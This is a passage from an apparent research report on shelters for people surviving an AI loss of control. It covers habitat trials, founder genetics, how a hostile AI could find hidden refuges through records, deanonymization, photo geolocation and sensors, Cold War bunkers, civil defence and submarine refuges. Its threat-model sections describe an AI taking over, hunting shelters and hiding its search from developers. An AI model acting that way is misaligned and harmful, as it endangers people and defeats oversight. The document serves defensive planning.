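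A Chinese trial, Lunar Palace 365, had better results. According to Turyshev, volunteers in a sealed laboratory recovered all their oxygen and water over 370 days, and the system recycled 98.2 per cent of its materials. The laboratory was in Beijing and could draw on the city's electricity, so the trial did not test an independent power supply or a long shortage of parts.

Mars-500 tested how people live together by confining six men in about 550 cubic metres in Moscow for 520 days. Their sleep and behaviour varied widely. The men had been carefully selected and knew when they would get out. A crew hiding from an AI might have neither advantage, and would also have families outside. Turyshev warns that an organisation that controls everyone's air and water can coerce them. He recommends guaranteed basic services, independent oversight and a way to settle disputes.

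The three trials total about 29 person-years, compared with 1,000 for the example refuge. Trials alone could never show that a refuge is reliable, because by Turyshev's method it would take about 3,000 years of trouble-free operation to be 95 per cent confident that a habitat has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a decade. Engineers would instead have to test the parts separately, cause failures on purpose and time the repairs.

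### How many founders

The number of people matters most if nobody outside survives. Small groups lose genetic diversity as relatives have children together, and geneticists measure the loss with the effective population, N, which is usually smaller than the headcount. A group with 40 mothers and 10 fathers has an effective size of only 32. After G generations, inbreeding reaches

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^G

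The 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980, sets an effective population of 50 as the short-term minimum and 500 as the long-term one. At 50, inbreeding rises by 1 per cent per generation and reaches 33 per cent after 40 generations, roughly a thousand years. At 500, it reaches about 4 per cent over the same period. Conservation biologists have since proposed doubling both numbers.

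The genetic estimates that Matheny cited for Polynesia and the Americas show that groups of fewer than 100 founders can survive, but not how often, because groups that died out left no descendants to study. Later arrivals may also have joined some of the founding groups.

Planners of voyages to other stars have tried to calculate the minimum group size. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018) gives a lower limit of 98 settlers, based on simulations in which the crew chose partners to minimise inbreeding and did not form fixed couples. Earlier estimates were 150 to 180 people and 14,000 to 44,000. The higher range came from multiplying statistics together, without a simulation, and aimed to preserve much more genetic diversity. A survey cited in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) put the median minimum population for wild species at about 5,000, but people,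 unlike wild animals, can plan their families and store food.

Turyshev concludes that no single population size fits every case. Keeping inbreeding below 5 per cent for 40 generations takes an effective population of about 390, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes about 1,990. He treats neither limit as a threshold for human safety. Frozen sperm and embryos could add diversity without adding people. He also objects to treating birth targets as instructions to residents, which is a danger in a refuge that counts on every woman having children.

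These numbers matter little in most loss-of-control scenarios where a refuge could help, because enough people would survive elsewhere for residents to eventually find partners outside.

### Losing skills

A group could have enough children and still forget how to make things. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that this happened in Tasmania because it had too few people to keep up the harder skills. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia its few thousand inhabitants stopped making bone tools and stopped eating fish.

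In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies them. The average skill changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary and N is the number of people learning from one another. The skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). That is about 83 people if α is five times β, 620 if it is seven times and 4,600 if it is nine times. A slightly harder skill therefore needs a much larger group, so a small population would keep simple tools and lose complex ones.

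Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, replied that the Tasmanians' tools suited their island, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environment than on population size. The Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and other game fed them better. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found the archaeological evidence for an effect of population size weak. They also doubted that people usually copy the best expert, since many learn from their parents. In a laboratory game by Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013), larger groups did preserve a complex task better, but the largest had only 16 players.

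The dispute over Tasmania concerns losses over thousands of years, but a sealed refuge could lose a skill as soon as its only dentist or reactor technician dies. Manuals and videos would help with whatever people can write down or film, but somebody still has to practise the rest. Planners could train at least two people for each essential job and have them teach a third inside the refuge. A refuge of 100 people could then cover only a few dozen trades, far fewer than an industrial economy needs.

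## How a hidden shelter could be found

A shelter that can keep its occupants alive for years will still fail if a hostile AI system finds it and can reach it. Before the shelter is sealed, its builders leave traces such as land purchases, permits, contracts, deliveries, phone records, payments and published plans. Once sealed, it gives off heat, vibration and other signals. An AI could search records from a data centre, but it would need sensors near the site to detect most of the signals.

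Most research on finding underground sites is military and concerns governments looking for other governments' hidden bunkers. It is therefore more relevant to an intelligent adversary than studies of fallout or asteroid impacts are.

### Traces left before the shelter closes

The search for AI data centres is a close parallel, because their owners often keep details secret. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, combines satellite images with planning permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. By late 2025 it had documented 13 large American sites. These held about 15 per cent of the computing power delivered to AI customers worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

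Small sites leave less evidence. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied whether countries could hide data centres from an international agreement, and noted that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less public attention. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, said that many sites are below 100 megawatts and that these are less likely to be reported. A refuge for 100 people would use about 1 megawatt or less.

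Some purchases would stand out more than others. The 219 tonnes of rice that 100 people need for ten years would fill about ten lorries and could pass for a delivery to any food warehouse. But a small nuclear reactor would come from one of a few suppliers, and a regulator would have to license it. AI chips would also stand out because few companies make them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million produced to their owners, though not always to a building.

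The people who know about a shelter may reveal more than its paperwork. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall et al., 1999), a study by the JASON group of scientists for the US military, reviewed the search for tunnels that North Korea had dug under the demilitarised zone. Hundreds of American and South Korean personnel searched with drilling rigs, seismic sensors and aerial photographs. They found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990, although defectors reported that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. Defectors were the most important source, and the searchers mainly used drills and sensors to locate precisely the tunnels they had already heard about.

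Someone who knew about Jebari's proposed settlement could also reveal it. With 150 residents replaced every year, 1,500 people would have lived there after ten years, in addition to the builders and suppliers. The US Congress's bunker under the Greenbrier hotel lost its secrecy because one person talked.

People who post anonymously online may be easy to identify. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles, then had AI agents search the web for the owners. The agents correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, where a human investigator would need hours. The researchers acknowledge that people who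 had linked their accounts are easier to identify than most anonymous users. Even so, a builder's anonymous complaint about an odd underground job could lead an AI to his name and then to his employer's contracts.

Photographs can also reveal a shelter's location. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested two inexpensive AI models on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and location data. The better model placed 26 per cent of them within 1 km of where they were taken and 58 per cent within 25 km, with a median error of 9 km, for about 17 cents an image. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) combined three photographs taken in the same area, which cut the average error to about 5 km and allowed the model to place a third of the cases within 1 km.

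Shop signs and other lettering appeared in 69 per cent of the photographs that the better model placed within 1 km of their true location, whereas plants, climate and terrain mostly showed only the region. A picture of workers on a bare hillside might therefore narrow the search to a circle 25 km in radius, about 2,000 square kilometres, but a road sign in the background could identify the valley.

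Published plans would be the easiest clues for an AI to find. A funding appeal, conference talk or planning application that names a site may end up in the text used to train AI systems, years before any of them has a reason to use it. Deleting the original page would not delete copies elsewhere. General designs give away less but still help a searcher. For example, anyone who has read Jebari's proposal would know to look for a small reactor as far as possible from any city.

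Builders could hide some traces by reusing an old building, keeping records on paper and employing few people. Giving the site a false purpose may work better than leaving its purpose unexplained. Shi and colleagues found that erasing revealing details from photographs reduced the share that the weaker of their two models placed within 1 km of the true location from 17 to 11 per cent. Replacing those details with ones that pointed to a different place reduced it to 2.5 per cent. Searchers who took a shelter for a mine or a grain store would similarly have no reason to look further, but the land, tax and delivery records would all have to be consistent with that use.

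### Signs of digging

Rubble from excavation could reveal a shelter. Giving 100 people 100 cubic metres of living space each would mean removing 10,000 cubic metres of rock. Once broken, the rock would take up roughly half as much space again and form a heap 3 metres high covering 5,000 square metres, most of a football pitch. Analysts already look for such heaps. In *Eyes on U* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019), researchers used waste piles, ponds and mining equipment in satellite images to find uranium sites they had not previously confirmed.

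Today's satellites could easily photograph a heap of that size. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show details about 10 metres across and cover the same ground roughly every five days. The sharpest commercial images show details of about 30 centimetres, and customers can order new ones. An AI could also search archived images from before and after the digging, which would remain available long after grass had covered the heap.

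Radar satellites can detect the ground sinking above a new tunnel by comparing the phase of the returning waves on two passes. Happer and colleagues report that the surface above a tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13 metres deep in English clay sank 2.2 cm in 23 days and 8 cm in 504 days. The settlement affects a strip five to ten times as wide as the tunnel. Deep tunnels in hard rock would disturb the surface much less.

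Digging is also noisy. Engineers used a laser to pick up ground vibrations from a one-megawatt boring machine working 50 metres down. The North Koreans hid the sound of their blasting by holding artillery practice nearby.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists geophysical sensing as a method that governments already use to detect underground construction. Builders could avoid most signs of construction by moving into a natural cave or an abandoned mine.

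### Signals from an occupied shelter

Most of the ranges in this table come from Happer and colleagues. Their study was mainly about working out what a known site was for, so the ranges suit a searcher who already suspects a particular place. Sensors have also improved since 1999.

| Signal | How a searcher senses it | From how far | What hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Thermal cameras | Orbit | Cloud, depth, spreading the heat over a wide area |
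| Exhaust air | Shimmer against a distant background | Several kilometres, from near the ground | Having no vents |
| Power line to the site | Magnetic sensors on an aircraft | Up to 40 km | Generating power inside |
| Motors and generators | Coils that detect weak magnetic fields | About 1 km | Shielding, natural magnetic noise |
| Vibration | Sensors in the ground | Up to 60 m in soil and 600 m in rock for the clearest signals | Quiet machines, depth, noise nearby |
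| Radio | Receivers that locate the transmitter | Depends on its power | Listening without transmitting |
| Movement at entrances | Satellites and drones | Orbit | Staying inside, sharing a busy entrance |
| The empty space itself | Gravity sensors or ground-penetrating radar | Tens of metres of rock for a large tunnel | Depth, natural caves nearby |

A sealed refuge with its own reactor would need no exhaust vents or power line, but it would still give off heat. With stored food, a refuge for 100 people releases about 0.9 megawatts. If that heat rose evenly through one hectare of ground, it would add 90 watts per square metre day and night, nearly a tenth as much as midday sunlight. Spread over a square kilometre, it would add 0.9 watts per square metre, less than a thousandth of midday sunlight. A refuge that grew crops under lamps would release more heat and need a proportionally larger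 area to spread it as thinly.

Thermal cameras in orbit are improving. The satellite company SatVu claims in *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets* (2025) to take thermal images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The older Landsat 8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 metres and passes over the same place every 16 days. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that cloud often blocks Landsat 8's view. An unheated chamber may also show up in thermal images, because the ground above it can warm and cool differently from the ground around it. NNSS, a US nuclear security site in Nevada, has funded research on the time of day when that difference is largest.

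AI systems that examine satellite pictures still struggle with small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres. In its test, it recognised every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The refuge would use between 0.3 and 1 megawatt. Large data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment, while small ones use the same air-conditioning units as ordinary buildings. This would help conceal a shelter in a town, but even a single cooling unit would look out of place on an empty mountainside.

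Gravity sensors detect the missing mass of a tunnel or chamber, which remains even when a shelter's equipment is switched off. Happer and colleagues calculated that an instrument flying at 100 metres could detect a long tunnel with a radius of 5 metres at a depth of 45 metres. By the same formula, an instrument on the ground could detect the same tunnel down to about 145 metres. *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (2025) reports a clear signal from a sensor driven over an underground room and a water reservoir, but the team chose the site because they had already seen an entrance.

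The instruments are much weaker for searching whole regions. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) gives a resolution of about 100 km for gravity measurements from orbit and 5 km from aircraft. Ground-penetrating radar generally reaches no deeper than 10 metres and finds nothing below 30, according to *Research on High-precision Detection Technology for Underground Space Information Data* (2024). In the tests that Happer and colleagues reviewed, searching with low-frequency radio waves required detectors 4 metres apart. At that spacing, covering the 2,000 square kilometres around a photograph's approximate location would take about 120 million measuring points. A layer of chicken wire at the surface would block the radio waves.

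A searcher would also find many places that were not shelters. *Detection of abandoned mines/caves using airborne LWIR hyperspectral data* (Shen and Roettiger, 2012) cites an estimate of up to 70,000 abandoned mines and caves in the United States. If a sensor wrongly flagged one in a hundred of them, searchers would have to inspect up to 700 sites. In his 2004 speech *Counter Underground Facilities*, Duckworth, who was leading research on the problem at DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for ways to tell a hospital from a hostile bunker when both were running on emergency power. DARPA's work had concentrated on active, occupied facilities, and he wanted new ideas for finding dormant ones. Unoccupied recovery caches would therefore be much harder to find than refuges.

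An AI would help searchers most by combining evidence. Happer and colleagues repeated the common view that there are "no silver bullets" for finding underground sites, because the decisive clues are scattered through a mass of other information. Duckworth noted that analysts were in short supply. An AI could read land registers, delivery notes and satellite archives together, which would remove much of the analyst shortage but would not provide more drilling rigs.

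### The arithmetic of staying hidden

Suppose a searcher has a fixed chance d of finding a particular shelter each year. The chance that the shelter stays hidden for T years is

(1 − d)^T

If a shelter has a 20 per cent chance of being found each year, its chance of staying hidden for ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The chance of staying hidden would be about 60 per cent if the yearly rate were 5 per cent, and about one in a thousand if it were 50 per cent. These yearly rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast an AI would find shelters.

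Building more shelters helps a great deal if the searcher has to find each one separately. With 20 shelters and a 20 per cent yearly chance for each, the probability that at least one lasts ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.107)^20 ≈ 90 per cent

But the shelters may have something in common, such as a funder's accounts, a contractor's files, a map or an official who knows every address. One leak could then reveal them all. Let c be the yearly chance of such a leak, and i the yearly chance of finding a particular shelter in some other way. The probability that at least one of n shelters lasts is then

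(1 − c)^T × [1 − (1 − (1 − i)^T)^n]

The table varies the share of risk that comes from a common leak but keeps each shelter's total yearly risk at 20 per cent, so any single shelter has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

| Yearly chance of a leak that reveals every shelter | Chance that at least one of 20 lasts ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 77 per cent |
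| 5 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 11 per cent |

If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a leak that exposes every shelter, the chance of avoiding such a leak for ten years is about 60 per cent. Even a thousand shelters could not raise the probability that at least one stays hidden for the decade above that figure. Money for a twenty-first shelter would be better spent on separating the records of the first 20. Each shelter would need its own funder, builders and suppliers, and there could be no central list. This would make it harder to train crews, share spare parts and check that the shelters work.

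For most shelters, the risk of discovery is probably greatest during construction, falls once the doors close, and rises again if an AI starts a deliberate search.

### Would an AI already know?

In the pessimistic view, an AI would do most of the work of finding shelters before it attacked. An AI that governments already relied on, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, could have lawful access to tax records, land registers and phone data. At the prices in the two studies, it could identify where a million photographs were taken for about $170,000 and investigate a million anonymous profiles for $1 million to $4 million. It would need no robots, and the shelters' occupants would have no warning.

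If the AI had already found 80 per cent of the shelters by the day of the attack and then found 20 per cent of the remaining ones each year, each shelter would have only a 2 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With 20 independent shelters, the chance that at least one lasted that long would be 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the AI had found none before the attack.

The optimistic view is that many suspicious addresses would not be shelters, and the AI would have to check them with drones or human helpers that it might need elsewhere. An AI that tried to take control prematurely would have had less time to read records. If people then shut down the networks, it would lose access to any records it had not copied. Searching for bunkers beforehand would also be risky, because developers who noticed would have good reason to switch it off.

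The evidence suggests that a large, purpose-built refuge would be hard to hide. A site with a reactor, 150 residents and a new crew every year would leave so many records that its planners should assume a well-placed AI knows about it. Places with few records seem harder to find, since the Korean search found only four tunnels in 16 years despite using hundreds of people with drills. An old mine stocked by a few families might escape notice for a long time, but it would also lack most of the equipment and skills that make a refuge useful for recovery.

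### Hidden, out of reach or ignored

A shelter that an AI discovers may still survive if the AI cannot reach it or has no reason to destroy it. If the yearly chance of discovery is 20 per cent, a shelter has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten years when the AI destroys every shelter it finds, and a 55 per cent chance when it destroys half and permanently ignores the rest.

Depth can put a shelter out of reach of an AI with few machines. Governments moved many facilities underground after the 1991 Gulf War showed that precision weapons could destroy almost anything on the surface. But an attacker could disable a deep shelter without digging down to the occupants, by blocking its air intakes. If the shelter has surface independence, the attacker could collapse the entrances and leave the people inside alive but trapped. They could not help with recovery unless they had the tools to dig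 their way out.

An AI might ignore a shelter because attacking it would set the AI back more than the occupants ever could. Planners can influence both sides of that comparison. If they spread supplies across twenty modest stores in ordinary towns instead of keeping all the machine tools in one refuge, an AI would gain little by destroying any one store. Spreading out supplies would not protect the stores from an AI that had already won and wanted no survivors.

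## What Cold War bunkers and civil defence achieved

During the Cold War, several governments built bunkers for their leaders, and a few also built shelters for most of the public. Leadership bunkers relied on secrecy or thick rock, and on getting a small number of people inside before an attack. Public shelters were in known places and relied on large numbers, regular upkeep and, in some countries, laws that made property owners pay. Neither kind was tested in the nuclear war it was designed for, so no one knows how well they would have worked.

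### The bunker under the Greenbrier hotel

In 1955 President Eisenhower told the US Department of Defense to plan for Congress to keep working after a nuclear attack, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018). The Army Corps of Engineers chose the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in the mountains of West Virginia about 250 miles from Washington. The hotel was adding a wing, which hid the construction of a bunker of about 10,500 square metres underneath. Builders finished the bunker in October 1962 for $14 million.

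The Nuclear Museum and Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* both give the bunker's depth as 720 feet. The Federation of American Scientists gives 20 feet, which is more plausible for a bunker directly below a hotel. The bunker could not have survived a direct hit, so its safety depended on the enemy not knowing where it was.

The bunker had 18 dormitories with 60 beds each, a clinic with an operating room, and halls for the House and the Senate. It had enough food for 1,000 people for 60 days. Bugas, who ran the site from 1970, says in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas* that there was enough diesel for 40 to 45 days, so the power would have failed before the food ran out. Once the doors closed, the air inside would have lasted 72 hours. After that, the ventilation system would have drawn in outside air through filters, so the bunker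 was not independent of the surface.

Twelve to 15 government employees kept the site ready, with fresh medicines and filters and a named person assigned to every bed. They posed as staff of Forsythe Associates, a front company that serviced the hotel's televisions, and spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time on television work.

Construction was harder to hide. Lorries brought huge amounts of concrete, and a contractor asked the hotel's manager what he planned to exhibit in a hall with 110 urinals. KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) adds that the town of about 3,000 people had a 7,000-foot runway. Many residents guessed that there was a bunker but kept quiet, partly because the hotel was the area's biggest employer. Most thought the bunker was for the president, so staff could deny that rumour without lying.

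The secret came out in May 1992, though Beckstead gives the year as 1993. An anonymous source told the journalist Ted Gup, who then visited the hotel. The hotel's historian believes the source was a federal employee who objected to paying for the bunker after the Cold War. According to the Deseret News article *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help*, the hotel's president denied everything to Gup but privately wanted to tell him the truth and appeal to his patriotism, which the government refused to allow.

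The Speaker of the House and the president's national security adviser asked the Washington Post not to publish Gup's article. The Washington Times broke the story on 29 May, and the Post ran the article two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reports that congressional leaders confirmed the story and said that exposure had always threatened the bunker's effectiveness. The government gave up the bunker, and by 1995 the hotel was running tours of it.

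The bunker stayed secret for about 30 years after it was finished. One exposure in 30 years is a rate of about 3 per cent a year, which would give a shelter a 71 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years. But this is only one case, and Soviet intelligence could have found out earlier without the press knowing. The secret also depended on nobody putting the local clues together, and an AI could have done that without an informant.

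### Other leadership bunkers and warning time

Mount Weather, in Virginia's Blue Ridge Mountains, would have sheltered the president, Supreme Court justices and Cabinet secretaries. Beckstead notes that it began as an all-male facility, which would have been a serious flaw in a place meant to repopulate a country. Raven Rock, a set of buildings inside a hollowed-out mountain in Pennsylvania, can now hold up to 5,000 people, according to the historian Garrett Graff in Fresh Air's *In The Event Of Attack, Here's How The Government Plans* (2017). The government partly mothballed it in the 1990s, then quickly restarted it after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

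Britain's main bunker, code-named Burlington, was in old stone quarries at Corsham in Wiltshire and had room for about 4,000 officials. They would have had to leave London during the crisis before a war, because Britain expected only about four minutes' warning of a missile attack.

The Greenbrier had the same problem, because it needed four to eight hours to prepare for Congress, and Washington was a five-hour drive or a one-hour flight away. This was workable in the 1950s, when Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but missiles cut the warning to minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War relic a tourist draw* reports that the bunker went on full alert only once, during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The government came within 12 hours of sending Congress there.

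Some leaders might not have gone to the bunker. Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, a Speaker of the House, said he lost interest in it when he learned his wife could not come. Chief Justice Earl Warren refused to leave Washington for the same reason, as Klein (2017) recounts in *Inside the Government’s Top-Secret Cold War Hideouts*.

A loss of control might give no warning, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where almost everyone is infected before the attack becomes visible. The decontamination showers in the Greenbrier bunker were meant to wash off fallout and could not have cured an infection. Officials who planned a power shutdown to stop an AI would be better placed, because they could choose when to do it and move people and supplies first.

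Better sensors can also expose a hiding place. From 1962 the US Navy always kept one of two command ships ready at sea as a refuge for the president, because planners thought the Soviet navy was too weak to find it. The government dropped the plan in the early 1970s, once satellites could track ships. A shelter that is hard to find today could become easy to find as sensors improve, perhaps sooner if AI systems speed up research.

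Some of these preparations were meant to aid recovery as well as survival. The Federal Reserve stored billions of dollars in a Virginia bunker to keep the economy supplied with cash until printing could resume. Post offices across the country held millions of forms on which survivors would list their living relatives, so that postal workers could reunite families. Paper forms would work just as well if people had shut down the networks to contain an AI.

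### Shelters for the public

The United States never required property owners to build fallout shelters. From 1961, officials looked in existing buildings for basements and inner rooms that would block radiation, marked them with signs and stocked many with water drums, medical kits and crackers. Each person was to have about 10,000 kcal for a two-week stay. That is roughly 700 kcal a day, a third of the diet in the earlier rice example. Congress approved about $208 million for the programme that year, a little over one dollar per American. Critics argued that shelters would make war more likely by making it seem survivable. The government later stopped replacing the supplies, and they went stale.

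Graff says that about 160 million tons of these crackers were made. This must be a mistake, since it would be nearly a ton for every American at the time. 160,000 tons would be plausible. He also describes how the government's ambitions shrank as weapons became faster and more powerful. Early plans would have evacuated whole cities, but by the end the public would have had to manage alone for weeks or months.

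Switzerland made shelters a legal duty in 1963. About 370,000 private and public shelters have room, in principle, for everyone in the country, according to *Shelters for the population*, a guide from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS). Where places are short, anyone who builds housing must include a shelter. Owners who don't build one pay 1,400 Swiss francs per place, and the money goes towards public shelters and renovation. Most shelters are reinforced concrete cellars with blast doors, an escape route and filtered ventilation, and families use them as storerooms or playrooms in peacetime.

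The fee is set at the average extra cost of a shelter place compared with an ordinary cellar. At that price, places for nine million people would cost about 12.6 billion francs. The cost is spread across new buildings, so no single budget ever had to cover it.

Finland has required shelters in larger buildings since the 1950s. Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023) says the interior ministry counted places for 4.8 million people, which is about 87 per cent of the population according to Defence24. The current rule covers new homes, offices and factories with more than 1,200 square metres of floor space. Sweden has about 64,000 shelters but never aimed to cover everyone, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a guide from its civil defence agency, MCF.

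| | Switzerland | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | In principle, for all 9 million residents | 4.8 million, about 87 per cent of residents | About 7 million, roughly two-thirds of residents |
| Time allowed to make a shelter ready | 5 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Planned stay | A few hours to a few days, perhaps repeatedly | Residents should have supplies for at least three days | At least three days |
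| Food | Occupants bring their own | Occupants bring their own | Occupants bring their own |

Since 1987, Swiss law has required only bunk beds and dry toilets in bunkers. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) advises households to keep about a week's food and nine litres of water per person. Beckstead's claim that the bunkers hold four and a half months of food does not match these rules. His figure may refer to the national reserves of food and fuel that Swiss companies must hold, which are stored elsewhere.

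The difference matters if people are trying to outlast robots that an AI cannot replace. At the failure rate in the earlier illustration, nearly 98 per cent of the robots would still be working after one week, compared with 62 per cent after four and a half months.

### Upkeep

After construction, most of a shelter's cost is upkeep. The concrete shell lasts 80 to 100 years, but the fans, gas filters and rubber seals last about 40, according to DDPS's *Modification de l’ordonnance sur la protection civile (ouvrages de protection)* (2025), the Swiss defence ministry's explanation of its new shelter rules. Many Swiss shelters have reached that age. Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a sealed filter whether it still works, so the ministry wants to replace old parts even when they look intact. But inspections can be ten years apart, and owners then have five years to act, so some parts could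 be 55 years old when they are replaced.

The problems with Finland's shelters come mainly from neglect. In a ministry study published by IEU Monitoring (2023), 91 per cent of shelters met the criteria for protection against conventional weapons and 83 per cent for gas and radiation. The study used surveys, interviews and 245 inspection records. A few shelters could not be made ready within the 72 hours the law allows, for instance because a faulty sewer valve would take longer to repair. Some owners were unsure how to run their shelter, and the person responsible was often a property manager looking after several buildings.

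A refuge kept ready for decades in case of an AI attack would have the same problems and far fewer people to inspect it. Its crew would need spare filters and a way to test them.

### Trials of crowded shelters

In the late 1950s and 1960s, American researchers shut volunteers in test shelters to see whether people could endure the planned two-week stay. At Princeton University, a couple and their three children stayed for 14 days. A US Navy laboratory kept 100 men in an underground shelter in California for the same period, and researchers in Pittsburgh tested groups of 30 for one or two weeks. Most volunteers stayed until the end. Heat was a major problem, because 100 people give off about 10 kilowatts and the room had little ventilation. Crowding, poor sleep and the lack of water for washing also wore people down. Groups with a trained leader coped better.

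These trials are good evidence that ordinary people can put up with two weeks of discomfort. But the volunteers knew that they could leave and that their families outside were safe. The navy's 100 men spent about four person-years in their shelter, compared with 1,000 person-years for the earlier example refuge.

### Shelter policy in 2025 and 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived interest in shelters. New Swiss rules that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the fee, which had been 400 to 800 francs since 2012, and widened the duty to include conversions and extensions that add living space. Public shelters without beds and toilets must now get them.

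The federal government will also pay for command posts and other civil defence facilities. Renewing about 200 of them will cost about 220 million francs over 15 years from 2027, or 1.1 million francs each, according to BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025). Officials expect to convert most of the other old sites, many of them into public shelters.

Money and staff are still a problem for Swiss civil defence. At the end of 2022 the cantons (regional governments) had about 880 million francs in shelter fees, but some had spent part of the money on other things. Most cantons refused to cover any shortfall. Civil defence had 57,000 members at the start of 2025 against a target of 72,000, according to Swissinfo, and may have only 50,000 by 2030.

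Latvia and Lithuania have passed laws requiring shelters in new buildings, and owners of existing buildings must adapt space for shelters. ERR News' *Estonia lagging behind other countries in the region on bomb shelter facilities* described Estonia as behind both countries, though Estonia could redirect about €200 million of European Union money to defence, including shelters.

The war in Ukraine also showed a weakness in the Swiss system, which assigns people to shelters near their homes. Air attacks in Ukraine were often sporadic while daily life continued, so in a similar war many Swiss commuters would be far from their shelters when an attack came. Swiss officials are now working on protection for people away from home.

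### How far the precedent applies to AI

Cold War planners expected an attack to end. Their enemy had a limited number of warheads, and fallout becomes less dangerous with time, so two weeks in a basement could save many lives. A hostile AI could keep attacking for years. With some drones, it could watch the exits of a public shelter until the occupants ran out of food. A pandemic would also outlast a stay of a few days.

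A human enemy would also have found it hard to study hundreds of thousands of shelters one by one, but an AI could read the records. Switzerland is compiling national data on its shelters, including their addresses and the approval numbers, serial numbers and installation years of their parts. These records help officials find shelters that need repair, but they would also give an AI inside the government's systems the shelters' locations and weak points in one file.

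The supply chain is another weakness. Swiss rules allow minor repairs only with original parts from the approved supplier. This keeps quality high in peacetime, but an AI that had taken over the supplier's systems could send faulty parts to every shelter that used them. According to Swissinfo, nobody makes the ventilation units for the smallest shelters any more.

Having many shelters would still protect people from an AI with few machines. An AI that could destroy 1,000 shelters a day would need about a year to destroy all of Switzerland's, and many people would never have been inside one. Secrecy would add little protection. Leadership bunkers are more vulnerable because there are few of them and they hold people whom an AI would have good reason to target.

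In a shutdown of power or networks, the useful parts of civil defence would be supplies, drills and inspections rather than bunkers. Households with a week's food and water would give officials time to organise deliveries, but a blackout could last much longer, so national food reserves would matter more. Drills would show which equipment had failed and which residents did not know how to use it. The decay of the American stocks shows why regular inspections and a legal duty to maintain supplies would also help.

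Governments can copy some civil defence measures much faster than others. Finland took about 65 years to build shelter places for 87 per cent of its people, and a Finnish official said that repairing or equipping every shelter at once would be impossible in an emergency. Household supplies, paper forms and printed instructions take months to prepare, and they would help most in a shutdown that people ordered themselves.

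## Submarines, islands and polar stations as refuges

Cold War bunkers protected people fairly close to home. Another approach relies on people who are already far from everyone else. Roughly 2,000 sailors are on patrol in missile submarines at any time, about 1,000 people spend each winter in Antarctica, and many small islands have a few dozen or a few hundred residents. Governments already fund the submarines and polar stations for other reasons, so using them as refuges could cost little.

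Of these three refuges, only submarines can hide their location. Islands and polar stations are remote, which might delay an AI system with few long-range machines, but their positions are public, so the system would still be able to locate them.

### Turning submarines into refuges

Navies build missile submarines to outlast a nuclear war without help. The submarines make oxygen and fresh water from seawater, which also cools their reactors, so they avoid the heat problem of underground refuges. In 2017 Turchin and Green proposed developing submarine refuges in steps, from small additions to existing boats up to a dedicated fleet.

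| Step | Time without outside support | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines as they are | 3 to 4 months | About 1,000 | Nothing |
| The same boats with extra supplies and a second mission | 4 months | About 1,000 | $1 million to $100 million |
| One retired boat rebuilt as a refuge | 6 months | 100 to 300 | About $1 billion |
| One new boat designed as a refuge | 2 years or more | 200 to 500 | $2 billion |
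| One giant "Ark" | 10 to 100 years | 2,000 to 5,000 | $20 billion, or up to $100 billion elsewhere in the paper |
| About ten new boats | 2 years or more | 2,000 to 5,000 | $100 billion |
| The same fleet, with a port island for each boat | 50 years | 2,000 to 5,000 | $200 billion |

The second step would be to put books, seeds and several tonnes of survival equipment on existing boats and add more women to their crews. If women made up half of most crews, the navies would have 20 to 60 refuges at little cost. In 2016 the US Navy had selected only 50 women for its missile submarines, enough for just a few on each crew.

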